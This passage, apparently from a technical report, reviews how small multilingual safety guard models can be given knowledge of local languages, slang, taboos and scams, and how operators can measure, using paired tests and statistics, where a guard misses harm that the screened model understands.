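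*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) trained separate probes for each of 18 languages, so its results don't depend on transfer from English. The AUC was at least 0.85 in all the better-resourced languages, but close to chance in Yoruba and Zulu in the later layers of all three models tested. The prompts were machine-translated, which may have lowered the scores for these two languages. Still, if a probe trained on Yoruba labels can't detect harm in Yoruba prompts, more English labels are unlikely to help.

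Li and colleagues' test of mixed-language requests is harder to interpret. Their probes scored close to chance, and training on ten languages instead of one lowered the average AUC by 0.006. But the probes also scored close to chance in English, so something other than language must have gone wrong.

Most of the models in these comparisons had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. Models of that size are much worse at Swahili than frontier models, so a probe on a frontier model may do considerably better.

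### Blind spots that a probe shares with its model

A probe can't detect harm in a text that the screened model doesn't understand at all, but the model can't give a useful answer to such a text either.

The danger is greater when the model understands the words but not why they are harmful. A user could ask for a polite customer-service message telling a buyer how to cancel mistaken instalments at a cash machine. A model that has never learned about the Taiwanese scam could write the message, and its activations might contain nothing for a probe to detect. A separate, much smaller guard could still catch it if the guard's developers know about the scam.

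A probe can also inherit the model's biases, which Khatri and colleagues warn could lead to disproportionate moderation of certain linguistic styles. For example, if a model associates a dialect with aggression, its probe may flag harmless messages in that dialect. Escalating flagged messages to a separate guard limits this kind of error, unless the guard learned the same association from similar training data.

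An operator can also skip the first stage for traffic it is known to handle badly. Suppose 3% of harmless traffic is in languages the probe handles badly, and the operator sends all of it to the second stage. If the probe escalates 5% of the rest, f rises from 5% to 7.85%. With a second stage as large as the screened model, the cascade's computation rises from 5.1% to about 8% of the screened model's. With a second stage a quarter as large, it rises from 1.35% to about 2.1%. This only helps if the second stage handles those languages better than the probe does, and it doesn't help with slang in a language the probe otherwise handles well.

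## Giving a small guard the knowledge it lacks

A cascade doesn't help with expressions that its first stage misses, and many operators can't read the activations of the model they screen. These operators have to improve the small guard itself. They can write down the missing knowledge and supply it with each message, train the guard on examples that contain it, or translate messages into a language the guard handles well.

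### Written rules supplied with the message

An operator can describe local scams or coded terms in the guard's instructions without retraining it. In *Chinese Harm-Bench*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps models of different sizes. Their test has 5,000 violations from the records of a large Chinese social platform, split equally among gambling, pornography, abuse, fraud and illegal advertising, plus 1,000 harmless texts. The model has to assign each text to one of these six categories.

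Three professional annotators, all native speakers, wrote the rules while checking the data. They began each category with no rules and read 2,000 candidate texts. When no existing rule covered a genuine violation, they added a rule or widened an old one, and they discarded texts that didn't belong in the category.

Liu and colleagues put the rules in the instructions of models they had not fine-tuned. They also gave the rules to GPT-4o, which wrote 3,000 training texts per category for fine-tuning smaller models. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the six categories.

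| Macro-F1 | Untrained, no rules | Untrained, rules in instructions | Fine-tuned on texts written without the rules | Fine-tuned on texts written with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight large commercial or open models, average | 0.64 | 0.72 | | |
| DeepSeek-R1, the best of the eight | 0.73 | 0.80 | | |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
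| BERT, a small encoder | | | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Adding rules to the instructions raised the large models' average by 0.08 but did little for the small ones. The 7-billion-parameter model got better at identifying fraud (0.09 to 0.37) but worse at identifying illegal advertising (0.45 to 0.32) and harmless texts (0.56 to 0.42). It seems to have had trouble handling so many rules at once.

The same rules helped far more when GPT-4o used them to write training examples. The fine-tuned models had the rules in their instructions in both conditions, so the last two columns differ only in whether GPT-4o had them when writing the examples. Giving GPT-4o the rules raised the 7B model's score from 0.57 to 0.77, about the same as GPT-4o's own score with the rules (0.78). A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 0.75. For the 7B model, F1 rose from 0.35 to 0.82 on gambling and from 0.38 to 0.75 on fraud, but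 only from 0.72 to 0.75 on abuse, which probably requires less specialised knowledge.

These gains are probably larger than an operator would see. The annotators wrote the rules from the same pool of texts that supplied the test, so every violation in the test fits some rule, while a new scam may not. The harmless texts also come from a collection of chatbot answers, which are easy to tell apart from posts on a social platform, so the test is a poor measure of false alarms on ordinary posts.

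A small guard may do better if it applies a policy one rule at a time. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for applying supplied policies, compares this approach with judging a text against the full policy at once. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard scored 22.5% with the full policy and 44.5% with single rules, and the larger one scored 23.6% and 52.4%. But checking 20 rules separately takes 20 passes, which removes much of the advantage of using a small guard.

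Training can also make a small model better at using the rules it is given. *AdaGuard* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter guard to do this, and it scored 88.2 on policies supplied at run time, compared with 88.8 for a general-purpose model with 26 billion parameters. The guard learned to reason only about policies where reasoning was likely to help. This matters for speed, because *LPG* (2026) found that guards ran more than ten times slower when they wrote out their reasoning. *LPG* proposes replacing the written reasoning with a few internal steps.

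### Looking up slang and coded terms

An operator can also search a glossary for terms that occur in the message and give the guard only the matching entries. If a glossary has 5,000 entries of 40 tokens each, supplying all of it would add 200,000 tokens to every check, while supplying two matching entries would add 80.

The single-rule results suggest that this selection would help, as does de Kock and colleagues' test on extremist forums. In that test, Llama 3.3 correctly defined about twice as many of one forum's terms when it had fuller instructions and example posts. But that model has 70 billion parameters, and a small guard might benefit less from the same material.

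Some raw material for such glossaries exists. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) offers 16,550 examples of "dog whistles", terms that sound innocent to most people but carry a hateful meaning for a particular group. The examples come from US Congressional records going back to 1900 and from Reddit posts between 2008 and 2023. Many of these terms also have an ordinary meaning, so a message that contains one may be harmless. Similarly, a glossary entry for "let him cook" would also match messages about dinner. Examples of both uses would probably help a guard more than a definition alone.

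A look-up also fails on anything nobody has listed. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to guards that store and retrieve past cases. Somebody has to encounter a case before the guard can store it, and stored cases generalise poorly to variants.

### Training on local text

*LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard that GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, built mainly from local internet comments. The guard screens English, Chinese, Malay and some Tamil, as well as Singlish, the local form of English that borrows from the other three languages.

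The training set has 26,207 texts. Of these, 20,333 are comments from Singaporean forums, 2,098 are comments that a language model rewrote as chatbot requests, and 3,776 come from public English datasets. To choose labellers, Tan and colleagues compared six language models with six human annotators on the same texts. The three models that agreed best with the annotators then labelled the whole set.

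Training on the Singaporean comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3, compared with 45.3 for the public English data alone. Using both raised the score only to 81.5. Tan and colleagues also tried translating local comments into Malay and Tamil with GPT-4o-mini, but this lowered F1. After reading the translations, they suspected that the model had softened toxic comments or missed their context.

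LionGuard 2 scored 88.1 on the Singlish part of RabakBench, a Singaporean safety test, while the next-best system scored 69.6 and Llama Guard 3 8B scored 55.2. RabakBench uses the same risk categories as LionGuard 2, which gives it an advantage over systems with other policies. On 391 new cases collected with native speakers, its lead over the nearest competitor was much smaller, at 2.4 points in Chinese and 8.3 in Malay. LionGuard 2 remained weak in Tamil, scoring 66.6 on RabakBench, below Google's commercial service at 73.4.

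LionGuard 2 gets much of its knowledge from a larger model. It sends each text to an OpenAI embedding model, which represents the text's meaning as 3,072 numbers, and a small classifier with only 0.85 million trained parameters turns those numbers into a verdict. When Tan and colleagues replaced OpenAI's embeddings with those of each of five other models, the Singlish score fell from 88.1 to between 44.6 and 64.2. The labelled comments were the same each time, so good local data couldn't make up for an embedding model that represented Singlish poorly.

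This design makes retraining fast. In a pilot test, the classifier trained in 60 seconds on an ordinary processor, while fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 8B on the same data took 16 hours on an A100 graphics processor. The fine-tuned guard scored four points higher on Singlish and about the same on the other test. But the design sends every message to OpenAI's service, and GovTech could have to retrain the classifier if the embedding model changes.

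### Learning from a larger model's examples

Forum comments are harder to collect for eight languages at once, and Tasawong and colleagues had few annotators who were native speakers of Southeast Asian languages. For SEA-Guard, they had larger models write and label the training data. This is a form of distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output.

First, a model wrote instructions for each combination of country, topic and intended level of harm. The 53 topics included food, festivals and politics. Gemma-SEA-LION, a 27-billion-parameter model trained on Southeast Asian text, then wrote prompts from the point of view of a person of a given age, sex and country. Four models wrote responses to these prompts.

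A model then rated every prompt and response ten times, reasoning afresh each time, on a five-step scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). For example, six ratings of "sensitive" (0.5) and four of "harmful" (1) average 0.70, above the 0.66 cut-off for a harmful label. Averaging lets doubtful cases get intermediate scores. Ten ratings per item would be far too slow for live screening, but the developers had to do them only once.

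Finally, Tasawong and colleagues removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label confidently. Among synthetic prompts, safe ones are often questions and harmful ones are often commands, and a guard that learned this pattern would fail on real messages. About 870,000 examples per language remained.

Thirty-two native speakers checked 100 examples each. They judged 79.5% to be good and 12.3% to be awkwardly written but correctly labelled. The remaining 8.2% were poorly written and wrongly labelled. At that rate, each language would have about 72,000 mislabelled examples, though Burmese would have more because most of the bad examples were in Burmese.

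The table shows results on prompts from SEA-SafeguardBench, with the sensitive items included. "Local" again means the average over the seven Southeast Asian languages.

| AUPRC | Everyday, local | Taboo, English | Taboo, local |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-Guard 4B | 98.8 | 58.3 | 61.2 |
| SEA-Guard 8B | 98.6 | 61.2 | 59.0 |
| SEA-Guard 12B | 99.0 | 59.7 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 97.3 | 56.8 | 49.0 |
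| Qwen3Guard 8B | 98.0 | 54.2 | 47.6 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 96.0 | 58.7 | 59.4 |
| LionGuard 2 | 78.5 | 46.7 | 41.9 |

On local taboo requests, the smallest SEA-Guard did about as well as the largest and slightly better than ShieldGemma, which has more than six times as many parameters. Its lead over the Qwen3Guard of the same size was 12 points in local languages but only 1.5 in English. If the training had mainly taught it about taboos, its English score should have risen too. The training seems to have improved the guard's judgement in local languages more than its knowledge of local norms.

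A guard built for one place may help little elsewhere. LionGuard 2 did very well on everyday English prompts (95.8) but much worse in the seven local languages, most of which it doesn't support.

The choice of base model also mattered. Tasawong and colleagues started from models that already did well on Southeast Asian tests, and several other models they tried didn't become good guards after training on 100,000 of the examples. This fits Hsu and colleagues' view that fine-tuning can't easily supply cultural knowledge the base model lacks. It also means SEA-Guard can learn only what the models that wrote and labelled its data knew. The same team built the guard and the test, so the two may share assumptions about what counts as harmful.

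More data didn't always help. Training on 200,000 examples per language gave average scores competitive with those from much larger sets, although Tasawong and colleagues kept the larger set to cover rare cases. Adding general safety data improved results on general tests but lowered them on cultural ones. TWGuard improved greatly on a narrower task with only about 535 unsafe examples, so an operator serving one country may need far less data than SEA-Guard used.

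### Transfer between languages

Most multilingual guards rely on machine translation for training examples and on training in some languages to improve results in others. PolyGuard's training data consists of 1.47 million translated examples and 0.43 million real conversations in its 17 languages. Kumar and colleagues trained separate versions on the two parts, which gives a rare direct comparison of the two kinds of data.

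| PolyGuard 7B, trained on | PolyGuard's own translated test (F1) | Outside multilingual tests (F1) | Other outside tests (share of harm caught) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated examples | 85.0 | 74.6 | 79.8% |
| Real conversations | 64.7 | 74.6 | 82.3% |
| Both | 83.8 | 74.9 | 81.3% |

On outside tests, training on the real conversations worked at least as well as training on more than three times as many translated examples. The real conversations look much worse on PolyGuard's own test, but that test was translated from the same English collection as the translated training data. The 0.5-billion-parameter version, however, did need the translated data. Its F1 on the outside multilingual tests was 65.1 without it and 70.0 with translated data alone. Removing the worst translations gave no consistent improvement.

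Most of Qwen3Guard's training labels came from larger Qwen models, which voted on each example. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the combined labels agreed well with a set labelled by people (F1 above 0.9). The developers also created pairs of examples with similar wording, such as a request to make a bomb and one to make a cake, so that the guard wouldn't learn to flag the phrase "how to make" by itself.

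The developers trained a stricter and a more lenient classifier on different proportions of safe examples, and applied the guard's "controversial" label wherever the two disagreed. The label therefore marks examples near the boundary of one company's policy, and doesn't come from asking people in different countries. A topic that is ordinary in Taiwan and sensitive in Singapore gets the label only if it falls near that boundary. An operator serving several countries would still have to find out which topics its users disagree about.

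CREST uses transfer most deliberately. Its developers translated a set of harmful prompts into 100 languages and ran the translations through XLM-R, a multilingual encoder. They averaged XLM-R's representations for each language and used the averages to group the languages into eight clusters. They then chose 13 languages with plenty of available text, one or two from each cluster, translated about 30,000 English safety examples into them, and fine-tuned XLM-R on the result.

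Training a guard directly on a language gave little advantage over training it on a closely related one. A version trained only on Hindi scored 83.9 in Assamese, compared with 84.7 for one trained on Assamese. In Sindhi, the Hindi version scored slightly higher than the Sindhi one, 86.1 to 85.6. Training on a more distant language worked somewhat less well. Across six languages from the Indian cluster, a version trained on Chinese scored 82.7 and one trained on Hindi scored 86.3. Training on both raised the score to 87.6, so adding Chinese still helped.

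The full version of CREST, with about 0.5 billion parameters, averaged between 82.6 and 86.3 in 11 languages outside its training data, almost as high as its 86.3 in English. But the tests were machine-translated, and at least two of the six contain only harmful prompts, so a guard could get a perfect score on those by flagging everything. In JailbreakBench, half the requests are harmful and half are harmless requests on the same topics, so flagging everything would give an F1 of about 67. CREST scored 71.5 on it in Hausa and 68.6 in Thai, which suggests that it often can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

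Transfer was also less successful on cultural material. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a test written with local norms in mind, the larger *CREST* model scored 56.8 and the smaller 69.4, while DuoGuard, a 0.5-billion-parameter guard, scored 76.6. Hindi examples can help a guard with Sindhi grammar and vocabulary but can't teach it a taboo that Hindi speakers don't share.

### Translating messages into English

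An operator with a good English guard can translate messages into English before checking them. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) built *X-Guard* to do this for 132 languages. It identifies the language of each message, uses a small model to translate any that aren't in English, and passes the result to a 3-billion-parameter guard.

Upadhayay and Behzadan suspected that translation models are trained on little harmful text and would translate it badly, so they trained theirs on a million examples of such text. Its BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 22.6 to 39.7 in languages the model had already learned and from 3.6 to 19.1 in languages they added. Many translations in the added languages were still far from the reference.

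X-Guard's accuracy was 97.2% in English and 70.4% across all 132 languages. The test uses the same 500 texts in each language, so translation accounts for nearly all of the difference. X-Guard was more accurate than Llama Guard 3 8B, which reads the original text, in Hindi (85.0% vs. 72.8%) and Thai (81.0% vs. 75.0%), but less accurate in French (70.4% vs. 87.2%) and Spanish (70.8% vs. 80.6%). An operator should therefore compare the two approaches in each language, including widely spoken ones.

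These results probably understate the problem, because Google's translation service produced the non-English test texts from English originals, so they contain little native slang. Upadhayay and Behzadan acknowledge that relying on translated data limits how well the system can understand slang or identify culture-specific harm.

X-Guard scored 97.0 in English and 86.1 in the local languages on the everyday Southeast Asian prompts written by native speakers, according to Tasawong and colleagues. Qwen3Guard 8B, which reads the original text, lost less than a point (98.7 to 98.0). On taboo requests, X-Guard scored 42.5 in English and 35.1 in the local languages, so it did poorly even when no translation was needed. Even a perfect translation of a Chinese sentence about giving a man a green hat doesn't include the reason it is an insult, so the English guard must still infer it.

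Better translation models would recover some of the loss. Gemini 3 Flash preserved meaning fairly well even through a chain of African languages, but running a model like that on every message could cost more than running a better guard. Translation also adds delay. Most guards write only a short verdict, but a translator has to write out the whole message in English before the guard can start.

### Keeping the guard current

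All of this knowledge goes out of date, and the newest slang is the hardest to keep up with, as it was for the parents in Mehta and Giunchiglia's study. A guard updated once a year would miss many new expressions for most of the time people use them.

Ming and colleagues describe a system at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, that has been updating a 1.7-billion-parameter guard in commercial use since April 2026. In the first two months, 15 new situations required an update, or about seven or eight a month. Sangfor's staff had previously managed three or four a month.

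The system looks for groups of at least 30 conversations that are unlike anything in the guard's training data. Staff and customers also report failures. Once staff have confirmed a problem, language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples of it, and the system checks them. It keeps every example the current guard gets wrong or is unsure about, plus some easy ones, and retrains the guard on these and the examples kept from earlier updates. The new guard replaces the old one if it has an F1 of at least 95 on the new problem and loses no more than five points on any earlier one.

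An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. The system resolved 14 of the 15 situations without further help. It failed twice on the remaining one, which involved a low-resource language, because the models that wrote the training examples were weak in that language. Automatic updating therefore works less well for some of the languages where guards most need it.

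Gambling is the clearest example of a gap in the guard's knowledge. Before the update, the guard caught 42.6% of requests for help with gambling and wrongly flagged 17.8% of harmless messages in the test. Afterwards, it caught 98.9% and wrongly flagged 1.5%. The harmless training examples were also about gambling, including requests for advice on avoiding it, so the guard couldn't just learn to flag the topic. The updates didn't damage its general ability. Its average F1 on six public tests rose from 85.3 to 86.8 over six rounds.

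The near-perfect scores on new problems come from Sangfor's customer traffic, and Ming and colleagues chose six of the 15 situations to report in detail. One of them is misinformation about territorial sovereignty, and what counts as such misinformation also depends heavily on whose standards apply. Llama Guard 3 8B scored below 1 on it, possibly because its policy doesn't forbid such statements.

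The 16 to 24 hours also do not include the time before anyone notices the problem. A new word in a small community may never appear in 30 similar conversations, and slang made of ordinary words may not look unusual enough for the system to find. To catch such terms, an operator still depends on reports from people who know them.

### Comparing the methods

Several of these methods work better together. In Liu and colleagues' work, experts wrote the rules once and GPT-4o turned them into thousands of training examples, which helped small models far more than the rules alone did. An operator who has only a few hours with native speakers could ask them to describe local scams, taboos and coded terms, have a larger model write examples from those descriptions, and then ask the same speakers to check a sample. The larger model must write the language well.

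The entries in the table are judgements based on the studies above. The evidence on slang is the most limited, because few of the tests isolate it.

| Method | Language | Culture | Slang | New words | Running cost | Dependence on native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the instructions | Little help | Some help, mainly for larger guards | Some help | Yes, once someone adds them | Longer text to read at every check | Moderate, to write and revise rules |
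| Glossary look-up | Little help | Some help | Yes, for listed terms | Yes, once someone lists them | A search and a few extra lines | High, to keep the list current |
| Training on local text | Yes, if the base model represents the language well | Yes | Yes | Only after retraining | No extra cost per message | High, to write the text and check labels |
| Training on a larger model's examples | Yes, if the larger model writes the language well | Some help | Some help | Only after retraining | No extra cost per message | Moderate, to check samples |
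| Transfer from other languages | Yes, especially from related ones | Little help | Little help | No | No extra cost per message | Low for training, high for testing |
| Translation into English | Some help | Little help | Little help | No | Translation of every non-English message | Low for training, high for testing |
| Continuous updating | Weak in low-resource languages | Yes, for problems someone notices | Yes, for common terms | Yes, about a day after confirmation | Monitoring, plus about 48 processor-hours of training per update | Moderate, to report and confirm problems |

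## How to measure the gap for a given pair of models

Most published tests score a guard by itself, so they can't show whether it misses things that the screened model understands. An operator can find out by running both models on the same items and comparing the results item by item.

### A paired test

Native speakers of each language variety write harmful messages and a harmless look-alike for each one. If a message uses a coded term as a threat, its look-alike uses the same term innocently. Without the look-alikes, a guard that flagged everything would get a perfect score. Some pairs also need a line of context. Sabadin and colleagues give the example "don't tell your mum about our chats", which could come from an unknown adult or from an older sibling planning a surprise, and no guard could tell which without knowing the sender.

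The operator then does four things with each item:

1. Ask the screened model to explain what the message means and what its author wants.
2. Have at least two speakers of the variety grade the explanation, without seeing the guard's verdict.
3. Run the guard on the message with the written policy and cut-off it uses in service.
4. Send the message to the screened model as an ordinary request and record whether it refuses.

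In the first step of a paired test, the model should see the whole message and get no hint that it contains slang, because real users don't give one. Denitto and Savoldi (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, varied both factors when they asked models to define queer slang. They showed the term either alone or in a sentence, and the prompt either identified it as queer slang or didn't, which made four conditions.

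Searching existing text for known terms is a poor substitute for writing new items. Denitto and Savoldi found 3,184 sentences containing a term from their list, but the term had another meaning in 58% of them, such as "tea" meaning the drink. They also removed harmful sentences, so their final set of 1,024 could provide only the harmless half of a test.

The fourth step is necessary because a model that can explain a message may still respond to it badly. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* sorted taboos by whether a model knew them and whether it behaved safely when a question involved them indirectly. In English, GPT-4o-mini knew the taboo but behaved unsafely in 68% of cases, and knew it and behaved safely in 27%. *ScopeBench* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.09) between how well models classified the scope of cultural norms and how often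 they gave harmful responses, across 21 models.

### Counting the four cases

Suppose an operator tests 200 harmful items in one variety. The counts are invented.

| | Guard flags | Guard passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened model understands | 96 | 64 | 160 |
| Screened model does not understand | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 108 | 92 | 200 |

A test of the guard alone would give a miss rate of 46% (92 of 200 items). Among the items the screened model understood, the miss rate is 40% (64 of 160). The other 28 misses are less urgent because the model probably couldn't have answered those requests usefully.

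An operator couldn't calculate the 40% from the two models' separate averages. If they knew only that the screened model understood 160 items and the guard missed 92, the number of items in both groups could be anywhere from 52 to 92, so the guard's miss rate among understood items could be anywhere from 32.5% to 57.5%.

Refusals change the figure again. Suppose the screened model refuses 100 of the 160 items it understands and answers the other 60, and the guard misses 36 of those 60. The miss rate that matters for the operator's risk is then 60%, and 36 of the 200 harmful requests (18%) get a harmful answer. With only 60 items, the 95% confidence interval for that miss rate is 47% to 71%. To get 200 items that the model answers, the operator would need to start with about 670 harmful requests.

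A guard may miss an item because it lacks knowledge or because of its policy or cut-off. To check, the operator can rerun the 64 missed items with a speaker's neutral explanation of the unfamiliar term. If the guard now flags 45 of them, missing knowledge probably caused most of those misses. The operator should add the same explanations to the harmless look-alikes, in case the extra text makes the guard flag more of everything. A small guard may also fail to use an explanation it needs, so the items it still misses are harder to interpret.

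### What published studies have measured

Searches found no study published by early December 2026 that combined speakers' grades of the screened model's explanations with a separate guard's verdicts on the same items, as this test requires. Several studies do part of it.

*The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap"* has a four-case table, but both halves of it describe the same model. Denitto and Savoldi test comprehension but don't include a guard. Mehta and Giunchiglia compare models' explanations of slang with young speakers' interpretations, but they ask the same models about safety and report only averages.

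*GrandGuard* (2026), a paper on chatbot safety for older people, comes closer because it tests both chat models and guards. When asked directly, most chat models identified at least 60% of the prompts as unsafe for older adults. The guards caught 5.7% to 38.0% of unsafe prompts. But these risks come from the user's circumstances rather than from unfamiliar words, and many guards' policies may not cover them.

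### Gaps that arise by chance

An operator that tests several varieties will want to know which one the guard handles worst. Some variety will always come last, even if the guard is equally good in all of them. An October 2026 paper by Sabadin and colleagues explains how to allow for this.

Suppose the true error rate is 10% in each of ten varieties, and each variety has 100 items. The measured rate in one variety has a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 percentage points. The highest and lowest of the ten measured rates are on average about 3.1 standard deviations apart, so the expected gap between them is 9.2 points. The table gives the expected gap, in percentage points, for other test sizes.

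| Varieties compared | 50 items each | 100 items each | 200 items each | 400 items each | 800 items each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

Halving the chance gap takes four times as many items. The chance gap is also wider when errors are more common. With a miss rate of 40% and 160 understood items in each of ten varieties, it would be about 12 percentage points.

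A permutation test checks whether the observed gap is larger than chance would produce. The operator pools the results from all varieties and randomly reassigns them, keeping the number of items in each variety the same. Any gap in the shuffled data is due to chance. The average gap over several thousand shuffles is the gap to expect if the guard performs equally well on every variety. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the observed one. If 75 of 5,000 shuffles have a gap that large, p is 0.015.

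In the eleven-language test, for example, the 8B Qwen3Guard's false-positive rates differed by 11.2 points between the best and worst languages. The gap expected by chance was 11.6 points, so ranking the languages by those rates would be meaningless.

Items from the same template or author tend to succeed or fail together, so the operator should shuffle them as a group. For the same reason, 200 variations on 20 ideas measure the gap much less precisely than 200 separate messages. The implicit-hate sentences in that test came from so few templates that the chance gap was about 1.7 times as large as it would be for independent sentences, or roughly what 50 independent sentences per language would give.

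### Why the usual interval fails

Researchers often use a bootstrap to put a confidence interval around a result. They draw new samples from the original items, with some items repeated and others left out, and recalculate the result each time. The middle 95% of these results forms the interval.

This works badly for the gap between best and worst. The highest rate minus the lowest can't be negative, so the interval can't extend below zero, and in practice it lies entirely above zero even when there is no true difference. Chance also inflates the original gap, and resampling adds more noise. In Sabadin and colleagues' simulations with ten varieties, the interval never included a true gap of zero. When the true gap was 10 points, the interval included it only 64% to 76% of the time, instead of the intended 95%.

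They recommend reporting the observed gap next to the gap expected by chance, with the p-value, and giving a confidence interval for each variety's error rate. The worst variety's measured error rate still tends to be higher than its true rate, because it ranked worst partly by chance. An operator can avoid this bias by using half of the items to find the worst variety and the other half to measure its error rate.

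### How many items to collect

If most varieties have an error rate of 10%, about 200 items per variety give an 80% chance of detecting one variety that is 10 points worse. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800 items per variety. These numbers are roughly the same whether the test covers 5, 10 or 20 varieties. If the error rate were 40%, detecting a 10-point difference would take about twice as many items, because results vary more as the rate approaches 50%.

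The operator needs 200 items for each rate being compared, so testing ten varieties with 200 harmful and 200 harmless items each takes 4,000 items. If the screened model understands 80% of the harmful items, the operator needs 250 of them per variety to get 200 that the model understands. An operator with a small budget would learn more by testing two or three varieties with the full number of items than by testing ten with 50 items each.

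### Translated items

Translating an English test is much cheaper than writing a new one, and the translations can be accurate. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), native speakers rated 50 translated prompts per language from 1 to 5 for naturalness and fidelity, and gave none a 1. Translating the models' responses back into English before judging them didn't change the paper's conclusion.

But even an accurate translation tests only whether a guard can process Telugu, not whether it recognizes Telugu slang or a scam common in Telugu-speaking areas.

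Translation can also change what an item tests. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report a joint test of two language models in ten languages by AI safety institutes and other government bodies from several countries. The Cantonese translations needed heavy editing because the translation software often produced Mandarin. The Canadian team evaluated the Cantonese answers under Canadian law. One copyright prompt concerned T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land", whose copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt no longer tested harmful use.

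### When speakers disagree

A guard can't consistently match human labels if the labelers disagree. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), labelers who classified posts as hateful, offensive or neutral had an average kappa of 0.47 across languages, ranging from 0.36 to 0.65. Agreement was even lower on scams, at 0.25.

Differences in agreement can be mistaken for differences in the model. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) compared Gemini's video labels with those of two native speakers per country.

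| Kappa | French | Swedish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two speakers | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Between Gemini and the speakers' labels | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Gemini's kappa as a share of the speakers' | 69% | 74% | 71% |

Gemini reached about 70% of the agreement between the speakers in both French and Italian, so most of the reason it seems much worse in French is probably the labels.

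*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that disagreement over how to label reclaimed language reflects people's different social positions and isn't noise. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that culture affects safety labels even in datasets not designed to reveal cultural differences. An operator should therefore keep every speaker's label and report the miss rate both for the items on which speakers agreed and for all items. A guard that does badly only on disputed items may need a different policy more than a larger vocabulary.

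### Language models as judges

Paying speakers to grade thousands of explanations is expensive, so an operator may want to use a language model instead. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five models as judges on five tasks in 25 languages. The models' verdicts were inconsistent across languages, with an average kappa of about 0.3, and especially so in low-resource languages. Neither larger models nor multilingual training directly solved the problem, though combining several judges helped.

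The joint government test compared the verdicts of a model acting as judge with those of human annotators. The two differed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. They differed on 5% or less in the other four languages, including Swahili and English. The amount of text available in a language is therefore an unreliable guide to how well a judge will do. Disagreements most often arose when a response began with a warning and then gave harmful information, which the judge often accepted.

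These figures come from an older judge, since the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) published a summary of the exercise in February 2025. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a later joint test in which judges assessed the actions of AI agents. The judges disagreed with people in about 23% to 28% of cases on average, and were more lenient than people in most languages. Judging a series of actions is harder, so the higher rates don't mean that judges have got worse.

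Other recent studies found closer agreement with human graders, though it was still higher in English. Zhang and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.96 between GPT-5.2 and human graders in English, and 0.80 to 0.83 on a sample from all ten languages. Native speakers checked only three of the other languages, and the graders used Google Translate for the rest. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), GPT-4o's score on a five-point harm scale exactly matched a native speaker's for 85% of responses in English, 81% in Chinese and 78% in Hindi. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was about the same in all three languages (0.72 to 0.75), so the real difference between them may be small.

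Many researchers don't check their judges this carefully. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers and found that researchers tended to trust judges too much and usually relied on only one. In its classification, only one paper combined verdicts from several judges.

Using a judge to grade explanations of slang is particularly risky, because a judge that doesn't know a term may accept a fluent but wrong definition. If the operator uses one, it should supply a speaker's explanation of each item as a reference and have speakers check a sample of the judge's grades in every language variety. An error rate measured in English is weak evidence of how accurately the judge grades in other varieties.

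### Items seen in training

Public test items often end up in training data, which may partly explain why Qwen3Guard did much worse on Young's new prompts than on published ones. In a paired test, if only the guard was trained on the items, it will catch more of them than it would in normal use, and the gap will look too small. If only the screened model was trained on them, it may explain expressions it otherwise couldn't, and the gap will look too large.

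Sabadin and colleagues recommend keeping test sets out of training data and replacing items regularly. Slang tests need new items anyway, and speakers can supply expressions that became common after both models' training data ended. The operator should keep the test items out of the guard's later training, even when they reveal a gap. To fix the gap, it can ask speakers for different examples of the same expressions, train the guard on those, and use the original test items to check whether the training worked.
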